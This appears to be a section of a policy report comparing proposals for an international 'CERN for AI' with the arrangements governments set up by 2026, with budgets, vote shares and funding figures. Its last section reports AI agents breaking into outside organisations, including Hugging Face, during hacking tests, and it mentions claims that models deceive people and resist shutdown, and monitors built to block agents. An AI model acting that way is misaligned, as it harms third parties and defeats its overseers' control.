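| The largest economies pay more than their proportional share | A large economy that pays no more than much smaller ones | ITER counts against it, since the United States took on about the same share as South Korea |
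| Leaders share only with rivals at a moderate distance | Renewed sharing after the gap has widened | The Quebec Agreement is awkward for it, though Britain was an ally |
| Large contributors get more votes | Equal votes despite unequal payments | CERN counts against it, while the wartime Combined Policy Committee fits |

Koremenos and colleagues intend their conjectures as general tendencies, so CERN alone does not refute their conjecture about votes. Another possible explanation for the ITER comparison is that Europe was the host and expected more of the local benefits.

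The basic funding prediction is harder to test, because nobody can directly observe what a state thinks success is worth. An analyst who infers the value from what the government paid will always find that the theory fits. Estimates of the losses at stake are a better guide. American losses from COVID-19 were forecast at $16 trillion, so even a 1 per cent yearly chance of a similar pandemic implies an expected loss of $160 billion a year. Research that reduced that loss by 1 per cent would be worth $1.6 billion a year to the United States alone. Yet BARDA, the American agency for such emergencies, had less than $3 billion for the five years to 2018. Either officials thought a pandemic much less likely or less costly than these figures imply, or they failed to act on what they believed. Budget papers from before 2020 could help show which explanation is right.

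## Design studies for an international AI research organisation

Several research groups have drawn up plans for an international AI research organisation, some of which include a budget, voting shares or a draft treaty. Working out these details can show whether the parts of a plan fit together and roughly what they would cost, but not that states would agree to it, because the planners can't commit a government's money.

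Many of the plans share the label "CERN for AI", although they want the organisation to do quite different things.

### What the organisation would do

In the most ambitious plans, several countries would build frontier AI together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could pool computing power, talent and data without the United States or China. According to the Paris Peace Forum's page on the same blueprint (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries, including the EU's 5 per cent. The blueprint suggests that bridge powers compete on reliability, because high-value industries want AI tools they can control and trust.

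In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues that building AI together would be safer. He compares today's developers to people who each put up a whole building alone because the law or mutual distrust stops them from cooperating. A team could make a better and safer building.

Other proposals concentrate on safety research. Ho and colleagues suggested an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. They also proposed a separate "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access to AI in poorer societies, much as the Gavi alliance does for vaccines. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier compares subnational, national and international bodies and concludes that an international one is best placed to study the risks of AI.

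Some plans are mainly for scientists. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposes an institute where like-minded countries would do AI research together. Reddel and Pataki write in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier European proposals focused narrowly on the use of AI in science and universities. Such an organisation could do a lot of good with much less computing power than a frontier company has.

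A joint organisation could also develop ways to verify agreements. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a "Designated Verification Project" to develop technology for checking whether states comply with limits on AI development. This unit would sit inside one project, but rival states could also develop verification technology together, as they did in the Joint Verification Experiment.

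The cheapest proposal, in the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), is an institute of about 14 resident scholars who would develop basic concepts for governing AI. It would need hardly any equipment, and its budget of $12 million a year would be roughly a thousandth of the annual cost of the best-documented plan for a European laboratory. Its model is the RAND Corporation, whose researchers spent about 15 years working out ideas for nuclear strategy such as deterrence and second-strike capability.

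### The European plan and its budget

That plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a European laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. They wanted it to have computing power comparable to that of the leading companies by 2026, which they estimated would require 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. The last column below shows each item recalculated from their stated assumptions.

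| Item | Assumption | Published cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | €13bn | €13.0bn |
| Connections between chips | 28% and 15% on top of the chip price | €5bn | €5.6bn |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14m each | €6.5bn | €6.6bn |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5bn | €4.5bn |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5bn | €0.9bn |
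| Maintenance and administration | Lump sum | €1bn | €1.0bn |
| Total | | €31.5bn | €31.5bn before rounding |

The energy figure assumes that the chips run at 80 per cent of capacity and that cooling and other losses add 25 per cent. Over three years, or 26,280 hours, this gives:

470,000 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 26,280 hours × €0.07 ≈ €0.9bn

The published energy cost is therefore about €0.6 billion too high, and the cost of connecting the chips is about €0.6 billion too low. These errors cancel, so the total still follows from the assumptions.

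The plan's most important assumption is the number of chips. Juijn and colleagues based it on the clusters companies had announced by 2024, and companies have since expanded very quickly. The plan's chips, connections and buildings would cost about €24.5 billion, which four American companies together now spend on capital in about two weeks. A research laboratory would not have to match all of that spending, but the plan's 200,000 superchips no longer guarantee that it would be close to the leading companies.

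Juijn and colleagues want a single hub for the staff and at most five for the computers. Chips have to exchange data constantly while they train a large model, so spreading them across every member country would waste much of their computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train on scattered machines. A fair-return rule that gave each member its own data centre would therefore be very expensive.

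The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes at once. Candidates include combining neural networks with formal logic, building systems with mathematically proven limits, and studying the internal workings of existing models. Juijn and colleagues argue that companies copy one another's methods and neglect approaches that might lead to trustworthy AI. They accept that Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies at what those companies already do well. They nonetheless propose buying enough chips to compete with them, because they expect that any successful approach will eventually need to be scaled up. They say the laboratory can rent out its computers if the research fails. The rent would recover only part of the cost, since chips lose value quickly.

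The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes how such an organisation would be run and funded. Programme directors would fund work at universities and companies, as they do at DARPA. In-house teams would handle work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. A board of member countries would have final control, and two independent expert boards would advise it. The first members would be EU states, associated European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The money would come mainly from the EU, member governments and companies, with some income from licences and renting out computers.

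### Testing the idea with a tool from business strategy

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) draws five concepts of a CERN for AI from existing proposals. It uses Porter's five forces, a method companies use to judge a market, to assess each concept's value and the problems of coordinating members and putting the concept into practice. The forces are the strength of existing competitors, the ease of entry for new ones, the availability of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers.

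The European plan does badly on several of these. It would buy most of its equipment from one dominant supplier, compete with companies with more money, and sell to customers who can already choose from several good models. The high cost of entry would protect it from later competitors only after it had paid that cost itself.

However, a research organisation does not need to make a profit. If it works on safety methods that everyone can use but nobody wants to pay for, its poor commercial position may be the reason governments fund it. The method is therefore more informative about a laboratory that sells AI models than about one that only does safety research.

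### Belfield's partnership between the United States and its allies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in September 2024. In it he compares three ways for Western countries to develop advanced AI and ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 on seven properties:

| Project | Legitimate | Secure | Safe | Non-adversarial | Peaceful | Hard to misuse | Feasible |
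|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One national project | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| US-led allied project | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five properties, but counting first places would be misleading because "peaceful" and "non-adversarial" overlap considerably and ranks do not show how large the differences are. The other advantages also depend on feasibility, since a project that never starts has none of them. Belfield presents the ranking as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

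The partnership would start with a pilot. Companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the governments would commit in advance to buying the next one. They would use those chips to train one frontier model, with strict testing throughout. If the pilot succeeded, they would decide every one or two years whether to invest again, much as CERN's members have approved one accelerator at a time. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, which would draw private and national projects into it without a formal ban.

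Allies would share the cost and contribute things the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories and cheap Canadian electricity. In return they would get access to the models and the right to be consulted, but probably no vote. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would run their security.

I think these terms undermine the ranking. Belfield expects an allied project to be more legitimate and harder to misuse because several democratic governments would take part. But those governments would have no formal power to stop the American government. He replies that they could withdraw, but that threat would weaken once they had helped pay for a data centre on American soil.

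### Intelsat as a model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has looked for a design that would give allies more control without losing American support. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and argues that satellite communications are a useful comparison, alongside particle physics and the atomic bomb, because AGI would be mainly commercial.

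The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. The 1961 report that recommended a moon landing to Kennedy after Gagarin's flight also recommended a global satellite system, so the same alarm led to both a national crash programme and a joint one. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted to win support in developing countries, and it needed other governments to build or permit ground stations. Pressure from a rival can apparently lead to a joint programme when the leading state needs its partners' consent.

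The United States began with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes, and the rules kept its share above 50 per cent. But on 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock, so that the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The founders had agreed quickly because their agreement was temporary. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

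Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules. The founding members would be the five English-speaking countries that share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus four that are essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is missing from the list in order to make it easier for China to join later. The equity would be divided like this:

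| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| Later members, companies and individuals | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions about the AI's basic goals, its release and its use would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

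How much this restrains the United States depends on who buys the last 23 per cent. Suppose that all the equity carries votes. The nine founders have 67 per cent between them, barely two-thirds, so the United States would need almost all of them or some support from elsewhere. Companies and individuals would have no votes, however. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and votes followed the remaining equity, the American share would be:

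52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes, and only the rule about the number of founders would stop it from deciding alone. A treaty could avoid this by fixing the American share at 52 per cent.

Forethought also considers what would happen if the United States took over the project. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, every founder could shut them all down, and the trained model would be encrypted so that using it required the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards are more convincing than a right to withdraw, provided the technology works. Companies would do the development under contract, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

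They also make it harder to persuade the United States to accept the plan. Forethought thinks that if American leaders expected AI to matter about as much as electricity, a shared project would appeal to them mainly because of its cost. If they expected AI to improve itself very rapidly, they would accept much larger costs, but they would presumably also be more tempted to keep control. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many details to be wrong. He wants a developed plan to be ready in case some event suddenly changes political opinion and opens a policy window.

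### Researchers and their pay

A new laboratory would have few experienced safety researchers to hire. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other non-technical safety work. The totals depend on which jobs count as safety, and the field has probably grown since then. The 3,000 staff in the European plan would be five times the estimated number of technical researchers, though many of those staff would be engineers or administrators.

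Public-sector pay makes recruitment harder. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. The normal pay ceiling for American civil servants was just under $200,000. Anthropic, a leading AI company, was advertising research jobs that started above $300,000, excluding shares. According to Juijn and colleagues, the best researchers can be offered shares worth millions of dollars. They also report that only 71 per cent of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13 per cent have left for the United States.

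The European budget's average pay of €500,000 a year would close much of this gap. Doubling everyone's pay would add only €4.5 billion, or 14 per cent, to the plan's cost, so civil service pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the size of the budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests one way to avoid these rules in the United States, which is to set up a federally funded research centre that works for the government but has the flexibility of a private organisation.

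The proposals also try to attract researchers with more than money. Reddel and Pataki would recruit a few famous scientists to attract the rest, as the British and American institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. Plenty of computing power would appeal to academics who cannot test their ideas at scale. Forethought's plan largely avoids the problem of recruitment, since the companies that won its contracts would already have the staff.

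Higher pay and better computers would mostly move researchers out of companies, so the laboratory would also have to train new ones.

### How much the danger might justify spending

The economist Charles Jones (2025) approached the budget from the other direction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts with what Americans seem willing to pay to reduce their risk of death. American policy typically values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of dying is worth:

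0.01 × $10m = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year of American GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, the amount comes to about 5 per cent of GDP a year. That much would be worth paying only if it removed the whole risk. Jones therefore also modelled spending that reduces the risk by varying amounts. He found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was justified under a wide range of assumptions, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

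For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is about $326 billion a year, more than 25 times the yearly cost of the European plan. The result depends heavily on how large the risk is and how far spending can reduce it, and researchers disagree about both. With only 600 technical researchers, a $326 billion budget would exceed $500 million per researcher, so most of it would have to go on computers or training, at least at first.

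Jones's estimate covers all spending on the risk and is not evidence for an international laboratory. If anything, it weakens the argument for sharing the cost, because the United States could justify paying for a whole project alone. The United States would then want partners mainly for their researchers, their chip factories and the legitimacy they bring.

### Speed, competition and secrecy

CERN took nearly five years to go from proposal to legal existence, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. A joint laboratory might therefore open with outdated computers and methods. The Centre for Future Generations replies that newcomers can still catch up, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which succeeded with relatively modest resources. That example is less encouraging for an organisation with many governments on its board than for a small, fast company.

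Contracting with existing companies is better because the project would start with their methods and staff. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* goes further by proposing that investors around the world be able to own shares in AI companies that work under government rules. It argues that this would be more practical than copying CERN, Intelsat or the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI is close. But shareholders might want a company to go faster when governments want it to slow down.

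A laboratory that did catch up might add another competitor to the race. In the models of technology races, a close contest usually gives states more reason to cut corners. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that racing could end in defeat by a rival, war or the loss of human control over AI. They do not think China is committed to racing to superintelligence yet, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

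Belfield and Forethought expect a joint project to reduce competition by absorbing its members' own projects. This works only if the members stop developing frontier AI elsewhere, and it does not reduce competition with countries outside the project. Belfield adds that rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because a government could not easily plan one in secret with several allies and companies involved. China might instead see the project as an alliance against it. The European laboratory would not reduce competition in the same way, since it would compete with the American companies without absorbing any of them. A laboratory limited to safety research or verification would largely avoid this problem.

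More members also mean more people who could leak secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did from Los Alamos. Belfield points out that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with close allies and develops weapons with them. Companies are not very secure either. RAND has defined five levels of protection for AI models, and in 2024 no company met the third, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Stopping a hostile state requires the fourth or fifth.

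The fourth and fifth levels would make recruitment harder. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, get permission to travel to conferences, and answer questions about their finances and private lives. Some facilities accept only citizens. A project that hoped to attract the world's best researchers would exclude many of them, and the rest could find easier conditions elsewhere.

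### Whether research should wait for an agreement

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that joint research diverts effort from enforceable limits on AI, and that political agreement should come first and create the conditions for technical work. The EU passed its AI Act before anyone had settled all the technical thresholds, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol gradually as experts reviewed the evidence.

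The ozone case supports this objection less than it seems to, because the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research before they had agreed on any controls. The nuclear test treaty of 1974 is a more mixed precedent, because the two governments signed it before the Joint Verification Experiment but brought it into force only afterwards. Research on verification can therefore be part of reaching an agreement. The objection is more persuasive against a laboratory for building frontier AI, which would need years of attention from the same diplomats and ministers and would not limit what anyone else could build.

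### What the nuclear and CERN comparisons are good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is harder to detect, that private companies do most of the research, and that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

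Hatz replies that most of the 43 works she reviews don't depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. They use nuclear history for its concepts, for warnings about what failed, and to show that governments have seriously considered radical plans. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and warns that rivals would see similar AI proposals the same way. That warning is fair for a project in which the United States has 52 per cent of the votes.

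This defence does not justify copying a nuclear institution's rules, because doing that does depend on the similarities. On detection, Belfield argues that AI may be easier to control than critics think. Each of the nuclear goods that suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. His argument applies to large clusters of new chips, and it would fail if developers learned to build dangerous systems with much less computing power.

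The comparison with CERN has different weaknesses. CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world* points out that CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans from one scientific discipline, with diplomats willing to help them. New organisations would have to include a wider range of countries and resist capture by multinational companies. Chatham House notes that CERN has inspired organisations in molecular biology and astronomy, so its approach can work in other sciences. But CERN and these organisations could publish nearly everything, and CERN's founders deliberately chose a subject with no obvious military use. Safety research and verification could follow that example fairly closely, but a laboratory that built frontier models could not, because it would have to protect them from theft.

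Europeans also disagree about who may use the CERN name. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, board members of a confederation of European AI laboratories, object in *The European Commission is playing with words* (Science|Business) that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what scientists have wanted for nearly ten years. They stress the autonomy that CERN's founders gave it in 1954.

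Even the Centre for Future Generations proposes less independence than that. It would set up its laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that EU governments create under existing EU law. National parliaments would not have to ratify a new treaty, so the laboratory could open sooner. However, it would depend on the EU's seven-year budgets, while CERN's members have a treaty obligation to keep paying until they leave.

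## What governments have set up for AI research since 2023

Governments have so far put much less into shared AI research than the most ambitious design studies propose. Since 2023 they have opened institutes that test AI systems, paid for computing power for scientists, and started a few research efforts with foreign partners. The table sorts the main arrangements by what they do.

| Arrangement | Main activity | Who takes part | Money |
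|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and safety research | Britain | About £66m a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing | United States | $10m a year |
| International network of institutes | Comparing test methods | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Mostly national budgets |
| LawZero | Safety research | A Canadian non-profit, with grants from Canada and Germany | C$300m |
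| RAISE | AI tools for scientists | EU, companies and foundations | Mostly in kind, no total |
| Genesis Mission | AI for science | US agencies and companies, and Japan | Over $5bn from agencies, $2.5bn in kind from companies, $1bn planned with Japan |
| European Future AI Initiative | New AI methods | Seven EU countries and companies | Over €1bn, partly in kind |
| International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel | Reviewing published research | Experts from many countries | No research grants |
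| Paris declaration, US-China dialogue | Setting common rules, talks | Governments, and companies in Paris | No research budget announced |

Of these, only LawZero, the Japanese part of the Genesis Mission, and the European Future AI Initiative involve several states paying for shared research or planning to.

### Institutes that test models

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

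The two institutes' main job is to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The British institute also does and funds research on keeping AI systems under control, and it has more than 100 technical staff. Neither government gave its institute legal power to demand access to a model when creating it, so the testers depend on agreements with the companies.

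An opinion piece in Mint calls the British institute the best-funded agency of its kind. It gives the British budget as about £66 million a year and the American one as $10 million. With the pound at about $1.33, the British budget is almost nine times as large:

£66m × 1.33 ≈ $88m

The British government granted its institute £240 million in 2025, enough for three to four years at that rate of spending. The American institute's budget is smaller than the $12 million a year that the Technology Policy Institute wants for 14 scholars. That budget doesn't cover all American spending on testing, because other agencies, including the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories, also examine AI models. Even so, the United States has one of the less well-funded testing institutes, although it has most of the leading AI companies.

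France launched its own institute, INESIA, in 2025. Business France's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page that promotes the country to investors, calls INESIA the leading European institute for AI evaluation and safety. The institute coordinates existing public bodies and has no separate legal identity.

In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. At the launch, members and charities pledged about $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run tests on the same models and found that small differences in method can change the results, which is a good reason to test together. Each government pays for its own staff, so the network is a small federated programme for testing.

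Two members, Britain and Canada, went a little further in October 2026, when they renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from May 2024. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share information on the risks of frontier AI, using the intelligence channels of the Five Eyes countries for sensitive reports. They will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The announcement gives no funding figure.

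### Panels, declarations and talks

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and about 100 experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel in August 2025 to do similar work for all UN members. Governments can use both to find gaps in research, but neither funds joint research.

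On 9 November 2026 six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. The repository could save testers much duplicated work, but the declaration includes no budget for building it. The United States, Britain and China were not among the first signatories.

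The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. The announced terms include no money for joint research. The two governments could later use the dialogue to plan something like the Joint Verification Experiment, but they have not announced any such plan.

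A third text, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, deals with science rather than safety. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed it in early October. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* reports that they pledged to give researchers wider access to AI tools, data, computing power and experimental facilities. The British scientist Curry (2026), in *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold*, calls the one-page document sensible and "rather innocuous", and notes that it commits its signatories to nothing specific.

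### LawZero's grant from Canada and Germany

Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 because he thought leading AI models were starting to deceive people and resist being shut down. Its researchers are working on "Scientist AI", a system that would monitor AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and block dangerous actions.

In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero C$300 million, a little over US$200 million. According to the Canadian technology site BetaKit, the money will pay for more researchers, a new office in Berlin and computing equipment in Canada, which two Canadian companies will provide. Some of the money will thus be spent in each country, much as it would be under a fair-return rule.

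LawZero, an independent non-profit, is the clearest case so far of two governments paying for the same AI safety research. The governments don't own it, so it isn't a joint laboratory in the usual sense. LawZero chose to be an independent non-profit to protect itself from pressure by markets and governments. Funding it through grants also avoids the years of negotiation that a treaty would take, but the grants last only as long as the governments want to renew them.

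C$300 million would fund the British institute for about two and a half years. That is a lot for an organisation that mostly needs researchers, but it would not pay for a computing cluster like those of the leading companies.

### Computing power for European scientists

The EU has concentrated on giving scientists and companies access to computers. By April 2026 it had 19 "AI factories" (centres linked to public supercomputers), according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. They offer computing time to outside users, who choose their own research questions.

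The EU also wants much larger centres, called gigafactories. In February 2025, the European Commission (2025) announced the first four, with about 100,000 AI chips each, and described the plan as "akin to a CERN for AI". The comparison is loose, because CERN's members own one laboratory and approve its programme, whereas the gigafactories will be separate data centres that groups of companies build and run with public help.

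The plan has since grown to seven centres. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, citing Politico, reports that the four smaller centres would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and the three larger ones 40,000 to 100,000 each, for a total of 220,000 to 600,000. Each bid needs the support of at least one national government.

RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a scheme for scientists who want to use AI in their own fields. Under its new pledging initiative, companies and foundations can offer models, computing power, software, data, training or money. The Brussels Times lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Sanofi and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first donors. Donors must show that their support goes beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the pledges every year.

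In one RAISE project, CERN will work with Mistral on what the two describe as the largest foundation model in physics. (A foundation model is trained on a large amount of data and can then be adapted to many tasks.) This joint research between a company and an existing international laboratory didn't need a new institution.

### The Genesis Mission and Japan

The largest public programme is the US Genesis Mission. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to speed up scientific research with AI, supercomputers and quantum technology, so most of its work uses AI rather than studying how to make AI safe. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 selected projects in the first year.

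U.S. federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) lists some of the contributions. The Defense Department expected to provide over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, together almost a third of the total. The National Science Foundation is spending more than $400 million on 20 test beds and $100 million on data that AI systems can use.

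The mission's budget is much smaller than that of the Manhattan Project, to which supporters have compared it. The Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, as a share of GDP, would be equivalent to about $131 billion today. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, it would be less than 4 per cent of that.

Japan became the first foreign partner on 4 June 2026. The US Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes a plan for each country to contribute $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese institutions will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology, new materials and robot-run laboratories. They will share supercomputers, including Japan's Fugaku.

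The partnership is a federated programme, since each country pays for its own institutions. The $500 million is also partly a valuation of things the countries already have. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said that the sum reflects computing power, data, facilities and expertise, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts*. (The article misprints each country's share as $500,000.)

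The two governments have agreed on one access rule, which gives visiting researchers the same permissions as local ones. When they signed, they were still discussing how to handle and share important data. Gil expected to announce more partners later in 2026 and said they would have to be strong American allies with democratic values. That condition rules out China, so the programme can't bring rivals together as ITER did.

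### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. It is the closest governments have come to the joint laboratories in the design studies. Its researchers will work on new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific discovery and models of the physical world, which predict the effects of an action instead of only producing text.

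According to the news site Libnanews, the governments are preparing a consortium under EU law that will pool their public computing capacity and own a non-profit company, the laboratory. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's director and first research topics.

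The French president's office puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, account for about €800 million over five years, in money, computing time and engineering help. The launch document does not break this down, so outsiders cannot tell how much cash the laboratory will receive.

The seven governments are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the offer equals this many chips running without pause:

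100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

Chips also need maintenance and sometimes sit idle. If they are in use 80 per cent of the time, the governments would have to set aside about 14,300 chips.

This is a useful amount for research. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so a year's allowance would cover three such runs on similar chips. But the best models have advanced a long way since then, and the laboratory will have to divide the hours among many projects. The Centre for Future Generations' proposed laboratory would have about 400,000 chips, about 35 times as many.

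It is also doubtful whether the €1 billion includes the public computing time. If it does, subtracting the companies' €800 million leaves about €200 million for 500 million GPU-hours, or 40 cents an hour. Cloud companies have typically charged several times that for a recent AI chip. At €2 an hour, the computing time alone would be worth €1 billion. The governments may be counting older chips, or leaving most of the hours out of the total.

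The joint laboratory's launch document doesn't specify how many computing hours each country will provide or at which sites. If the chips are spread across seven countries, the laboratory may not be able to combine enough of them for its largest experiments. The founders want both open science and new companies, and they have not yet decided how to license the results and models.

### From the July incidents to December

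In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Employees of AI companies later issued a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

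The break-ins were sudden and easy to understand, so they fit the description of focusing events fairly well. If the weak form of the pressure claim holds, governments should have become more likely to fund research afterwards. The main steps were these:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Under way before July? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | More US agencies join the Genesis Mission | Yes, for a number of months | Faster science and a stronger defence industry |
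| 30 July | EU invites bids for seven gigafactories | Yes, since February 2025 | Catching up in AI |
| September | Canada and Germany fund LawZero | LawZero dates from 2025, the start of the grant talks is unclear | "Recent events" and Canadian independence |
| 25 September | United States and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Unclear | Risks, benefits and serious incidents |
| Early October | Kyoto Vision | Partly, since it follows a US policy paper from July | Faster science |
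| 13 October | Britain and Canada renew their partnership | Yes, since May 2024 | Advancing AI and emerging risks |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | Partly, since it builds on earlier summits | Misuse, loss of control and incident reporting |
| 2 December | EFAI | Unclear | Competition and dependence |

The incidents look more influential when judged by the order of events than by the stated reasons. The gigafactory call came within three weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, but the plan reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) was already 17 months old. The Genesis Mission's expansion had also been in preparation for months.

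LawZero's grant is the research funding most likely to have resulted partly from the incidents. In the announcement, Bengio said that "recent events" had shown safety to be a core capability. He didn't name the events, and he may have meant warnings by AI company researchers as well as the break-ins. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave a different reason: strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". He may have had both reasons, so it is unclear from the quotations how much each mattered.

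The Paris declaration and the US-China channel respond more directly to the kind of danger the incidents revealed. The declaration calls for urgent results on incident reporting and mentions risks from growing autonomy. Its preamble lists the efforts it builds on, including a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", but not the employees' letter. The letter may still have influenced ministers, but the official texts show little sign of it.

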